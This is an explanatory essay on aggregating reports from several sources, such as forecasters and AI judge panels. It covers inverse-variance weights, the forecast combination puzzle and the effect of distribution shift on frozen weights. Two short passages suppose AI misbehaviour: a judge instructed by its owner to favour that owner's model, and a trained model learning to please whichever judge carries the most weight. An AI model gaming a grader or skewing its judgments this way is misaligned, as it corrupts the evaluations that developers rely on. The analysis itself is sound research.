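# Robustness of learned weighting schemes to distribution shift and adversarial sources

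## Learned and fixed ways of combining sources

Many decisions depend on combining several reports about the same quantity into one answer. Newspapers print the average of economists' growth forecasts. Research groups ask several people to label the same image and keep the most common label. AI developers have several language models grade the same text and then combine the grades. Forecasters, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have each worked on this problem, often without reading one another's work, and they use much of the same mathematics.

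A *source* is anything whose report enters the combination: a forecaster, a human rater, a sensor, an AI judge, a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs) or a client that contributes updates to a jointly trained model. The *aggregation rule* is the function that turns the reports into one result. A *fixed rule* contains nothing fitted to data; the usual ones are the equal-weight mean, the median and the majority vote. *Learned weights* are set separately for each source using past data, which may be known answers, agreement among the sources or a running track record.

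### A panel of AI judges

Human grading of long answers is slow and expensive, so developers commonly use a language model instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstatter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of diverse models, arguing that a single large judge is costly and biased towards its own model's output. Later that year Google DeepMind (2024) built such a panel for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether a long answer is fully supported by a supplied document. Its three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from different developers because a judge may give higher scores to models of its own family.

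Suppose three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 3 on a ten-point scale. The mean is 6 and the median is 7. If past checks had shown that the third judge is nearly always right about answers of this kind and the other two are often wrong, the best estimate would be much closer to 3. Finding that estimate requires information about the judges as well as their scores. Ahn (2026) notes in *AGORA*, a paper on weighting AI judges by reliability, that most ensembles average or take a majority vote and that only some weight their members.

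The same choice of weights arises when a benchmark combines scores from several tests, and choosing equal weights can decide a ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores models on four tests of factual accuracy and ranks them by the plain average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 and GPT-5 scored 61.8. GPT-5 was far ahead on the test that allows web search (77.7 against 63.9) but behind on the other three. Raising the search test's weight from 25 to 27 percent, and lowering the other three equally, would have put GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

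### Fixed rules

The equal-weight mean adds the reports and divides by their number. The median is the middle report when they are sorted. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, so with three sources it equals the median. For categorical reports, the majority vote picks the most common category.

Francis Galton visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and found that the mean of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's weight. The median guess was within nine pounds of it, and Galton recommended using the median. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of half a century of work, finds little consensus on which of the two forecasts better, though trimmed means seem useful when the individual forecasts vary a lot. Ahn's results for a panel of five AI judges are similarly mixed. On 1,600 news summaries, the mean and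 the median performed about equally, with rank correlations to human ratings of 0.521 and 0.523. On 360 dialogue responses, the mean did better, at 0.672 against 0.643, perhaps because some of the rating scales had only two or three points, so the median produced many ties.

The classical argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added and approaches certainty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces much of the confidence in AI panels to this theorem, but the independence it requires turns out to be rare.

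A fixed rule needs no fitting, but it works best only under particular conditions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that majority vote is the optimal way to combine equally accurate models, as when one model answers the same question several times. When the sources differ in quality, equal weights waste information, which is a reason to learn the weights instead.

### Weights from known answers

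Clemen (1989) recounts in *Combining forecasts* that Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula for combining two estimates in 1818, but concluded that it was no use in practice because it required knowing how the errors were distributed. The difficulty remains, because the best weights depend on the accuracy of each source, which has to be estimated from a limited number of past cases.

The modern literature starts from a 1963 comparison of two forecasting methods by the statistician Barnard. He found the newer method superior, but the simple average of the two beat both, as Granger recalls in his retrospective *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* (2001 reprint). In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) asked whether a weighted average would do better still. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, setting the weights from each one's past errors. Their main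 conclusion was that the composite can have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. They also objected to the habit of discarding the worse forecast, because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information".

Their reasoning carries over directly to judges. Let each judge's score equal the true quality of the answer plus an error that averages zero, so that the judge is unbiased, and write σᵢ² for the variance of judge i's error. If the weights wᵢ sum to one, the weighted average is unbiased as well. If the errors are also independent, its error variance is

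w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ².

Moving a small amount of weight from judge j to judge i changes this sum in proportion to wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ². At the minimum, no such move can reduce the sum, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every judge. The weights are therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ² and are called *inverse-variance weights*. The resulting error variance is one divided by the sum of the 1/σᵢ².

If three judges, A, B and C, have independent, unbiased errors with variances 1, 4 and 4, their inverse variances are 1, 1/4 and 1/4. These sum to 3/2, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

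| Judge | Error variance | Equal weight | Its share of the combined error variance | Inverse-variance weight | Its share of the combined error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| B | 4 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| C | 4 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| Total | | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Learned inverse-variance weights cut the error variance by a third, from 1.0 to 0.67, which reduces the typical error by about 18 percent. The equal-weight mean of all three judges has the same error variance as judge A alone, so adding B and C improves accuracy only under the learned weights. One concern is that the learned weights shift the main source of the remaining error from B and C to A.

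When errors are correlated, the formula needs the full covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every source's error and the covariance of every pair. The optimal weights are then Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. This requires estimating six numbers for three judges and 55 for ten. A source's optimal weight can even be negative. If the panel had only A and B, and their errors had a correlation above 0.5, the rule would subtract part of B's score to cancel the error it shares with A. Bates and Granger already doubted that correlations could be estimated well, and suggested ignoring them and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its summed squared past errors. Later comparisons, which Wang and colleagues review, mostly supported this advice.

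Another way to set the weights is to regress the known answers on the sources' reports and use the coefficients. Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a regression with no constant and with coefficients that sum to one gives exactly the same weights as the covariance formula. They preferred to drop both restrictions. A constant term lets the regression correct a panel that is always half a point too generous, but it also means estimating more quantities from the same data.

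Yes-or-no votes need a different weight. For independent voters, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives a source that is right with probability p the weight log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of its accuracy. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time gets 2.20, and a judge who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.405. One 90-percent judge therefore outvotes five 60-percent judges who all disagree with it, because their weights add up to only 2.03, whereas the five would win a simple majority vote.

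All of these methods need cases with trusted answers, which for AI judges usually come from human annotation. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared the automated judge for one part of their image-question test with human raters and found a rank correlation of 0.64. A similar check on every member of a panel would provide data for setting the weights.

### Weights from agreement, and from a track record

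Often no trusted answers exist. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, address this problem for patient records in which several observers report on the same patient. Their method estimates each observer's error rates together with the probable true answers, based on how the observers agree and disagree over many cases.

The approach moved into crowdsourced labelling and from there to AI judges. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) simulated six independent judges of uneven quality and learned their weights without true labels. The weighted vote beat the uniform majority vote, even when most of the judges were reasonably good. Ahn's method is similar. It treats the quality of each answer as a hidden quantity and gives more weight to judges whose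 scores rise more steeply with it. On the news summaries and dialogue responses, it reached rank correlations of 0.556 and 0.705, compared with 0.521 and 0.672 for the mean. Ahn also drew 60 random panels of five judges and measured how unevenly the judges in each panel agreed with one another. The gain over the mean tended to be larger when agreement was more uneven. This fits the three-judge example, where equal variances would give equal weights and therefore no gain over the mean.

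Forecasters are easier to weight because the outcomes eventually become known, which gives each forecaster a track record. Bates and Granger proposed several methods for updating weights from that record. One counts squared errors only over the most recent ν rounds. Another counts all rounds but discounts the old ones. If each round counts 1.1 times as much as the one before, an error from ten rounds ago has about 39 percent of the influence of the newest. A third method moves the weights only part of the way from their previous values towards the new estimate, so that they change more gradually. Computer scientists separately developed multiplicative weights rules, which shrink a source's weight by a factor after each error.

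*Frozen weights* are fitted once and then left unchanged in use. Weights can be frozen or updated whatever evidence they are fitted from, because a designer can refit them every month from known answers, agreement or a track record. Relying more on recent data lets the weights adapt faster, but Wang and colleagues relay the econometrician Allan Timmermann's warning that such rolling and discounted schemes make the estimated weights noisier and work quite poorly when the sources' relative accuracy is stable.

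### When conditions change

The inverse-variance weights for the three judges are correct as long as the variances stay at 1, 4 and 4, the errors stay independent and the judges stay unbiased. Several events can break these conditions.

*Distribution shift* is a difference, intended or not, between the data used to fit the weights and the data they are applied to. For example, human annotators may have checked the judges on short factual answers, while the panel now grades long legal drafts, on which judge A is no better than the others. An *adversarial source* chooses its reports to mislead the aggregate, alone or with others. If the owner of judge A enters its own model in the competition and instructs the judge to favour it, the answers may be just like the old ones, but A now reports on them differently. The family bias that worried Google DeepMind falls between the two. A judge that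 favours the style of related models without any plan to deceive is not adversarial in this sense, but weights fitted on answers from unrelated models would not reflect the bias, which would appear only when the judge graded a related model's answer.

Optimising a model against the combined score changes the outputs that the sources grade, but not the sources themselves. A panel's combined grade is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. Once developers train a model to raise that grade, the model may learn to produce whatever the most heavily weighted judge likes. *Goodhart's law* describes the general tendency of a proxy to lose its link with the goal when it is optimised.

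In statistics, the *contamination rate* is the fraction of reports or sources that may be arbitrarily wrong, so one bad judge out of three is a rate of one third. A rule's *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of corrupted sources that can push the aggregate arbitrarily far. For a mean of n sources it is 1/n, because a single unbounded report can move the mean any distance. Learning the weights does not change this breakdown point if they are all non-zero. The median of three sources has a breakdown point of two thirds, because two of them must be corrupt to move it arbitrarily far.

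The *effective number of sources* measures how unequal the weights are, which the breakdown point does not. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For non-negative weights that sum to one, it equals the actual number of sources when all the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. For the three judges, the squared weights are 4/9, 1/36 and 1/36, which sum to 1/2, so the effective number is 2 instead of 3. If the judges were in fact equally accurate, the learned weights would leave as much error variance as a plain mean of two of them.

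Kohli uses a similar name for a different measure, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which depends on the correlation among errors and ignores the weights. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, it is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 language-inference questions, each with labels from 100 people, and found an average error correlation of 0.391. By Kish's measure, the nine judges are therefore worth 2.18 independent ones, whereas the weight-based measure counts an equal vote among them as nine. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted roughly 94 percent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the result only to 72.2 percent. The judges had fairly similar error rates, from 28 to 36 percent, so weighting was unlikely to help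 much in any case, but the result suggests that it is optimistic to assume A, B and C make independent errors.

The assumption still makes the tradeoff easy to see. Learned weights lower the error variance from 1.0 to 0.67, but every point of error in judge A then moves the result by two thirds of a point, twice as far as under equal weights. In practice, even the reduction in variance is uncertain, because simple averages often beat fitted weights on ordinary data, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. How much does the heavier weight on judge A increase the error if that judge gets worse, starts to lie, or becomes the one everyone tries to please?

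## Why fitted weights can lose to equal weights when nothing changes

A designer fits weights for judges A, B and C to one sample of past cases, and a different sample would have given her different weights. This sampling error can make fitted weights less accurate than equal weights even when every source behaves as before. It is the most common explanation for the forecast combination puzzle.

### The evidence for the puzzle

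In *Combining Forecasts*, Graham Elliott and Jie Liao (2025) compared the simple average of forecasts with an average weighted by regression. They used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose quarterly predictions go back to 1968, and tested all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. Regression weights always do at least as well as the simple average on the data used to fit them, but on other data the simple average did better in about half of the groups.

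Fitted weights also failed to beat equal weights in most, but not all, results from other forecasting problems. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) tried a range of weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Few beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Andreas Graefe reanalysed a study of US presidential elections meant to demonstrate Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging, which weights forecasting models by their past performance. The method's error was 31 percent higher than that of the simple average. However, Robert Winkler and Spyros Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the unweighted average.

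The choice between fitted and equal weights affects a fairly small part of the benefit of combining. J. Scott Armstrong's handbook chapter, also called *Combining Forecasts* (2001), collects 30 comparisons in which an equal-weight average reduced error by about 12.5 percent compared with the typical single forecast. Armstrong recommends unequal weights only to people with good information about which method should be most accurate.

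### What a noisy weight costs

The effect of estimation error is easiest to see with two sources. Let them report y₁ = μ + e₁ and y₂ = μ + e₂, where μ is the true value and the errors average zero, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. The combined report is wy₁ + (1 − w)y₂. For a fixed weight w, its error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

A fitted weight is not fixed in this sense, because it depends on the sample that produced it. Write it as w = w̄ + u, where w̄ is the average weight over all the samples the designer might have drawn and u is the sampling error in the one she has. The error of the combined report then splits into two parts:

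[w̄e₁ + (1 − w̄)e₂] + u(e₁ − e₂).

The part in brackets is the error that the constant weight w̄ would have produced. The rest is the sampling error in the weight, multiplied by the gap between the two reports. Suppose that the weight comes from old cases and is independent of the new reports. Since u averages zero, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The total error variance is therefore

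w̄²σ₁² + (1 − w̄)²σ₂² + 2w̄(1 − w̄)ρσ₁σ₂ + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂).

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula and its extension to any number of sources. The last term is zero for equal weights, since nobody estimates them. For fitted weights it is positive unless the two sources agree perfectly, in which case the weight makes no difference.

If two sources have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the optimal weight on the better source is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, which gives an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give (1 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.625, so knowing the variances perfectly lowers the error variance by only 0.025, or 4 percent. Because the difference between the two reports has a variance of 2.5, a fitted weight w that is right on average gives an error variance of 0.600 + 2.5 × var(w). The gain over equal weights disappears once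 var(w) reaches 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. A designer whose fitted weight typically falls between 0.5 and 0.7 would therefore do just as well with equal weights.

A fitted weight needs more than about 24 past cases to beat equal weights on average. Fitting the weight amounts to regressing the gap between the true answer and y₂ on the gap between y₁ and y₂. By the usual formula for a regression slope, the weight's variance over T cases is roughly 0.6 / (2.5T), or 0.24/T, which falls to the break-even value of 0.01 at T = 24. With 12 cases the expected error variance is 0.65, which is worse than with equal weights. With 100 cases it is 0.606, about 3 percent lower than with equal weights.

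If the same data set produces both the weight and the reports, the two may be correlated. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combined report then has a bias equal to the covariance between w and y₁ − y₂, even though neither source is biased. They conclude that supposedly optimal weights are not guaranteed to beat equal weights or even the individual forecasts. In their simulation, however, the squared bias was negligible, and the loss of accuracy came almost entirely from the added variance.

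### A simulation with thirty observations

The estimation-error account goes back at least to *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009), which supported it with a small simulation and a second look at an earlier study of forecasts during the 2001 US recession. Claeskens and colleagues reran one of Smith and Wallis's simulation designs a million times for each setting. In this design, each value in an artificial time series depends on the previous two values plus a random shock. One forecaster uses only the latest value, and the other uses only the value before that. Both forecasting models have their true parameters, so only the weight has to be estimated, from 30 observations.

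The table gives the error variance for three of the settings. The middle column of results uses weights based only on the two error variances, and the last column uses the full optimal formula, which also includes the covariance.

| Relative accuracy of the two sources | Equal weights | Fitted, ignoring the covariance | Fitted, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
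| One error variance about a third larger | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| One error variance more than twice the other | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

The full formula raised the variance by 3 to 4 percent when the sources were equally accurate, but lowered it by more than 15 percent when one was far worse. In the second row, the true optimal weight on the worse source is about 0.27, far from one half, and using it would have reduced the variance to about 1.41. Having to estimate the weight from 30 observations eliminated that entire reduction.

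The simpler weights did better in that row because they are much less noisy. When two sources share most of their errors, their reports rarely differ by much, so a regression has little information about which one to weight more heavily. The ratio of their error variances is easier to estimate, because a shared error pushes both variance estimates up together. For two equally accurate sources with normally distributed errors, a large-sample calculation shows that the loss from estimating the simple weights is about (1 − ρ)² times the loss from estimating the full formula's weights. In the first row the error correlation is 0.73, which gives a factor of 0.07. The simulated losses were 0.003 and 0.038, close to that ratio. This explains the old advice to ignore covariances, which Smith and Wallis also endorse.

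They also concluded that the simple average's advantage in the recession study was too small to matter in practice. On this view, the puzzle is often a near tie that the simple average happens to win.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain why fitted weights lose to equal weights only if the optimal weights are not much better than equal ones, since a large advantage would outweigh the error. Elliott and Liao therefore asked how large the advantage could be. With n sources and T past cases, estimating weights that sum to one raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (n − 1)/T. Fitted weights beat equal weights only if the relative gain from the optimal weights is larger than this.

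The forecasters in the survey data had similar error variances, and every pair had positively correlated errors, in most cases strongly so. Elliott and Liao then drew random correlation matrices that shared these features, with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For the great majority of these matrices, the gain from optimal weighting was below 5 percent. With seven forecasters and 100 past cases, the loss from estimating the weights is 6 percent, which exceeds the gain for nearly all of the matrices. Even with 200 cases, a long record for quarterly forecasts, the loss exceeds the gain for about 90 percent of them.

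Fitted weights can lose partly because equal weights are optimal in many more situations than one would expect. They are optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, so that each source has the same total covariance with the panel. This can hold even when the sources are correlated and the correlations differ. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) gives a condition of this kind that also covers combinations of whole probability distributions, under a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score.

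Equal weights do badly, however, when several panel members are near copies of one another, which should worry anyone who assembles a panel of AI judges. Elliott and Liao simulated eight equally accurate forecasters, two with independent errors and six that closely resembled one another. The best policy is to drop the six and average the two. With 100 cases for fitting, regression weights had an error of 1.61, compared with 1.74 for the simple average. Weights based on individual accuracy also had an error of 1.74, because every forecaster was equally accurate and the redundancy shows up only in the covariances, so the advice to ignore covariances fails here. A procedure that searched for the best subset and averaged its members did better still, at 1.53, since it only had to choose which forecasters to include.

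When Elliott and Liao changed the panel to seven independent forecasters and one that overlapped slightly with all of them, the order reversed. The simple average scored 1.16 and the regression weights scored 1.23.

### A dissent about the cause

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) accepts that the puzzle exists but argues that its root cause is instead the two-step procedure forecasters usually use to build a combination. They first fit each constituent model to the data separately, then fit the weights while holding the models fixed.

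They argue that the error curve is flat near the best weight, so a small mistake in the weight has an effect proportional to its square. In the two-source example, missing the best weight by 0.1 raises the error by 0.025, but missing it by 0.05 raises it by only about 0.006. The constituent models' parameters were tuned for each model's own accuracy, not for that of the combination, so the combination's error curve is generally not flat in those parameters and small mistakes in them have a proportional effect. With enough data, the variability from estimating these parameters dominates completely. A related paper, *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022), proves that estimating the weights contributes no variability to the combination's performance "at first order".

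As a result, standard statistical tests have great difficulty telling two sets of weights apart. Frazier and colleagues compared fitted weights with equal ones in a simulation where the best weight was 0.25. The usual test favoured the fitted weights less than half the time for every sample size under 1,000. In another simulation, where the true advantage was small, the usual test detected it in about 1 percent of runs with 5,000 observations, while a version that accounted for the two-step fitting detected it in 65 percent. Some published ties between fitted and equal weights may therefore be real differences that the test failed to detect.

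Their remedy is to fit the models and the weights together in a single step. They tested this on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index by combining two volatility models, which they fitted on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and evaluated on the following 15 years. Equal weights scored 3.3481, weights fitted in the second step scored 3.3459, and the one-step combination scored 3.3596, where higher is better. They call these training-period scores, which looks like a slip, since fitted weights cannot score worse than equal weights on the data they were chosen to fit. In tests on the later period, they found no evidence that the two-step weights beat equal weights, but very strong evidence that the one-step combination beat both.

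Zischke and colleagues write that their result conflicts with that of Claeskens and colleagues, although they consider it compatible with Smith and Wallis, who discussed only finite samples. Part of the conflict is about sample size. The extra term var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂) shrinks in proportion to 1/T, whereas the effect of errors in the constituent models shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so a large-sample analysis drops the first and keeps the second. But with 30 observations and a possible gain of 4 percent, a term of size 1/T is enough to determine whether fitted weights beat equal weights. The simulation by Claeskens and colleagues shows this, because the puzzle appeared even though their models had no estimated parameters.

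Researchers still dispute how often each mechanism is responsible in practice. Errors in the constituent models affect the equal-weight average and the two-step weights alike, because both use the same models. These errors can hide a difference between the two, but it is hard to see how they alone would make the average more accurate. They do explain why a one-step combination could beat both. Clements and Vasnev (2021) report in *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* that a simple average gave dramatically better volatility forecasts for the Dow Jones index. The forecasts they combined are just averages of past volatility over different periods, so there seems to be no first step to go wrong. Frazier and colleagues reply that volatility is never observed directly and that estimating it counts as a first step. This may be right, but it stretches the explanation to cover almost any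 noisy measurement.

The remedy also works only when someone can refit the sources, as an econometrician can with her own models. A newspaper that averages economists' forecasts cannot re-estimate the economists, and a developer who buys grades from three companies' language models usually cannot retrain those either. For such panels, only the weights can be fitted, and errors in estimating them make the combined result less accurate.

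### Unit weights and equal portfolios

Psychologists met the same problem when predicting outcomes from test scores and grades. These predictors are the sources, and regression is the usual way to combine them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) compared regression with *unit weights*, a method that puts all the predictors on the same scale, uses prior knowledge to decide whether each counts for or against, and adds them up.

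Unit weights predicted better than regression in some of his examples and worse in others. One example used ten variables to predict the grades of 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois. The sum with unit weights had a correlation of 0.60 with grades. The regression reached 0.69 on the students used to fit it, but only 0.57 in cross-validation, on students left out of the fitting. Unit weights also did better, by 0.48 to 0.38, at predicting how the faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. But regression did much better, by 0.46 to 0.34, at separating neurosis from psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients, using 11 scores from a personality test. Sample size partly explains the difference, since the Illinois sample had nine students per weight and the psychiatric sample had 78 patients per weight.

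Dawes's unit weights also require judgement, because someone who knows the field has to choose the variables and get the signs right. An equal-weight panel contains no fitted numbers, but it too depends heavily on judgement about whom to invite.

The weights that minimise a portfolio's variance follow the same formula as the optimal weights for correlated forecasts, with returns in place of errors. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio with putting an equal share into each asset. Across seven data sets, none of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on return per unit of risk or on the paper's other measures.

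They also calculated how much data the optimised weights would need. With parameters typical of US shares, the standard method requires about 3,000 months (250 years) of past returns to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets. Doubling the number of assets doubles the requirement, as expected from the fraction (n − 1)/T. The absolute numbers do not carry over to forecasters or judges, because the standard method has to estimate each asset's expected return as well as the covariances. Expected returns are notoriously hard to estimate, and weighting a panel of unbiased judges involves no equivalent task.

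### A learned combination that won

The best-known success for learned weights came in the 2018 M4 competition, where entrants forecast 100,000 time series from business, economics and other fields. Second place went to FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), which Pablo Montero-Manso, George Athanasopoulos and colleagues described in a 2020 paper of the same name.

These series are often too short to fit a separate set of weights to each one, so FFORMA learns one rule for all of them. It holds back the end of each series, forecasts the missing part with nine standard methods and records each method's error. It also describes each series by 42 features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern. A machine-learning model (gradient-boosted decision trees) then learns which features go with small errors for which methods, and turns the features of a new series into nine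 weights. The weights for a strongly seasonal series are therefore based on how the nine methods did on thousands of similar series.

FFORMA scored 0.838 on the competition's combined error measure, where a simple benchmark method scores 1. The organisers' equal-weight average of three exponential smoothing methods scored 0.898. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the weights, since FFORMA also had a larger and more varied set of methods. Still, the reduction of nearly 7 percent is larger than most of the possible gains Elliott and Liao found among their similar forecasters, and there was enough data to achieve it.

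FFORMA is consistent with the estimation-error account. It had far more past cases for each learned quantity than a survey with 40 shared quarters, and its nine methods differed in accuracy because a method that ignores seasons is much worse on seasonal data. FFORMA assumes that what holds for one series holds for others with similar features, which was safe in a competition where the organisers cut the training and test periods from the same series.

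### How many cases are enough

Elliott and Liao's cost formula makes it possible to put rough numbers on the contest. Let V be the error variance under the optimal weights, G the amount by which equal weights exceed it, and s the variance of any noise in the known answers. Fitted weights break even when the number of past cases is about

T = (n − 1)(V + s) / G.

The noise s matters because the "true" answers are rarely exact. For economic forecasters, s is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and for AI judges, it is the disagreement among the human annotators who supply the answers. The table gives the formula's results for the two-source example, judges A, B and C, and the two panels of eight from the simulations.

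| Panel | Equal-weight variance | Optimal variance | Break-even cases, exact answers | Break-even cases, answers with noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges A, B and C (variances 1, 4, 4) | 1.000 | 0.667 | 4 | 10 |
| Eight sources, six of them near copies | 0.734 | 0.500 | 15 | 45 |
| Two sources (variances 1 and 1.5) | 0.625 | 0.600 | 24 | 64 |
| Eight sources, almost independent | 0.156 | 0.143 | 75 | about 600 |

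The formula is an approximation and is unreliable at four cases. It also assumes the best conditions for regression, so the real requirements will tend to be higher. But these limitations hardly matter because the differences between the rows are so large. For a panel as unequal as A, B and C, fitted weights beat equal weights after only a few cases. For the last panel, noise in the answers raises the number of cases required eightfold, because the forecasters' average is already much more accurate than the answers used to check it.

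Whether fitted weights beat equal weights depends at least as much on how much the sources differ in accuracy as on the amount of data. Kohli's nine language models were so similar in accuracy that weighting their votes hardly helped. When sources are this similar, a designer has little reason to fit weights, however many annotated cases she has. If one source is clearly better than the rest, even a crude weight will capture most of the benefit, and shrinkage, which pulls fitted weights part of the way towards equality, may capture it more safely.

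Correlated errors can favour either equal or fitted weights. If all the sources are equally accurate and share their errors to the same degree, equal weights remain optimal and fitting only adds noise. If the overlap is uneven, as with the six near copies, fitting can improve accuracy, but only with the full covariance formula or a search over subsets. The full formula may also assign negative weights. For two sources with variances of 1 and 1.5, it does so when their error correlation exceeds 0.82, which is not unusual among the professional forecasters in the US survey.

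The time and money needed to collect enough cases vary greatly from one field to another. At one outcome per quarter, 600 cases would take 150 years. A developer can pay to have 600 answers annotated much sooner, though many evaluation sets are smaller than that. Small sets are also a concern for methods that learn from agreement, such as Ahn's AGORA. Forecasters can lengthen their record only by going further back, to years when the economy and perhaps the forecasters themselves were different. Elliott and Liao point out that a regression over such a period estimates the average of the weights that were best at different times, which may not be the best weights at any one time.

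## What happens to fitted weights when the data distribution shifts

Weights fitted to past cases reflect how the sources behaved in those cases. If the sources behave differently in the cases where the weights are used, more past cases will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong weights. This error adds to the estimation error from small samples, and frozen weights usually have both.

### Four changes that make old weights wrong

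A source's accuracy can change. A company that sells access to the language model used as judge A may replace it with a new version whose errors the designer has not measured. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of AI judges, evaluates MiniMax-M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 as four separate judges.

The correlation between sources' errors can change even if each source's accuracy stays the same. Two judges may start making the same mistakes because their developers trained them on the same data. Two judges that make the same mistakes on short answers may also make different mistakes on long ones.

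A source can also start to use the scale differently. A judge that starts scoring every answer one point higher still ranks the answers correctly, but its scores become biased. If a judge starts scoring everything between 4 and 6, it loses influence on a plain average because its scores hardly vary.

The mix of cases can change even if every source handles each type of case exactly as before. If judge A is excellent on short factual answers and ordinary on legal drafts, its average accuracy depends on what share of the panel's cases are legal drafts.

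### The cost of keeping the old weights

Suppose that the sources stay unbiased, and let S be the covariance matrix of their errors on the new cases. A designer who knew S would use the optimal weights v = S⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀS⁻¹**1**). She is still using the frozen weights w, which also sum to one. The error variance of her result is wᵀSw, and writing w as v + (w − v) splits it into three terms:

wᵀSw = vᵀSv + 2(w − v)ᵀSv + (w − v)ᵀS(w − v).

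The middle term is zero. Every entry of Sv is the same number, by the definition of v, and the entries of w − v add up to zero because both sets of weights sum to one. The excess error of the frozen weights over the new optimum is therefore exactly

(w − v)ᵀS(w − v).

The equal weights e = (1/n, …, 1/n) have an excess error of the same form. They do better than the frozen weights whenever

(e − v)ᵀS(e − v) < (w − v)ᵀS(w − v),

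which means that they lie closer to the new optimum, with S defining the distance. How well w fitted the old data does not enter into this condition.

In the three-judge example, the frozen weights on A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Suppose A's error variance rises from 1 to 9 while B and C stay at 4. The optimal weights are now about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41, with an error variance of 1.64. The frozen weights give 4.22 and equal weights give 1.89, which are 2.59 and 0.25 above the optimum.

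Once A's error variance reaches 2, the frozen weights are no longer more accurate than equal weights, even though A is still clearly the best judge, with half the error variance of B or C.

The break-even point for any single source follows from a short calculation. If source i's variance rises by Δ, the error variance rises by wᵢ²Δ under the frozen weights and by Δ/n² under equal weights. Let G again be the advantage that the fitted weights had before the change. Equal weights overtake them once

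Δ(wᵢ² − 1/n²) > G.

For judge A, the bracket is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3 and G is also 1/3, so a rise of 1 in A's variance is enough. For judge B, the bracket is negative because its weight of 1/6 is below the equal share of 1/3. An increase in B's variance therefore affects the result less under the frozen weights than under equal weights, so no such increase alone could make equal weights better.

The table shows the mean squared error for several changes to the panel. When a judge becomes biased, the mean squared error is the error variance plus the squared bias of the combined score.

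| Change on the new cases | Frozen weights | Equal weights | Best single set of new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A's variance rises from 1 to 2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| A's variance rises from 1 to 9 | 4.22 | 1.89 | 1.64 |
| B's variance rises from 4 to 12 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.75 |
| Every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.39 | 1.10 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| A becomes two points too generous | 2.44 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
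| A third of the cases are drafts on which A's variance is 4 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

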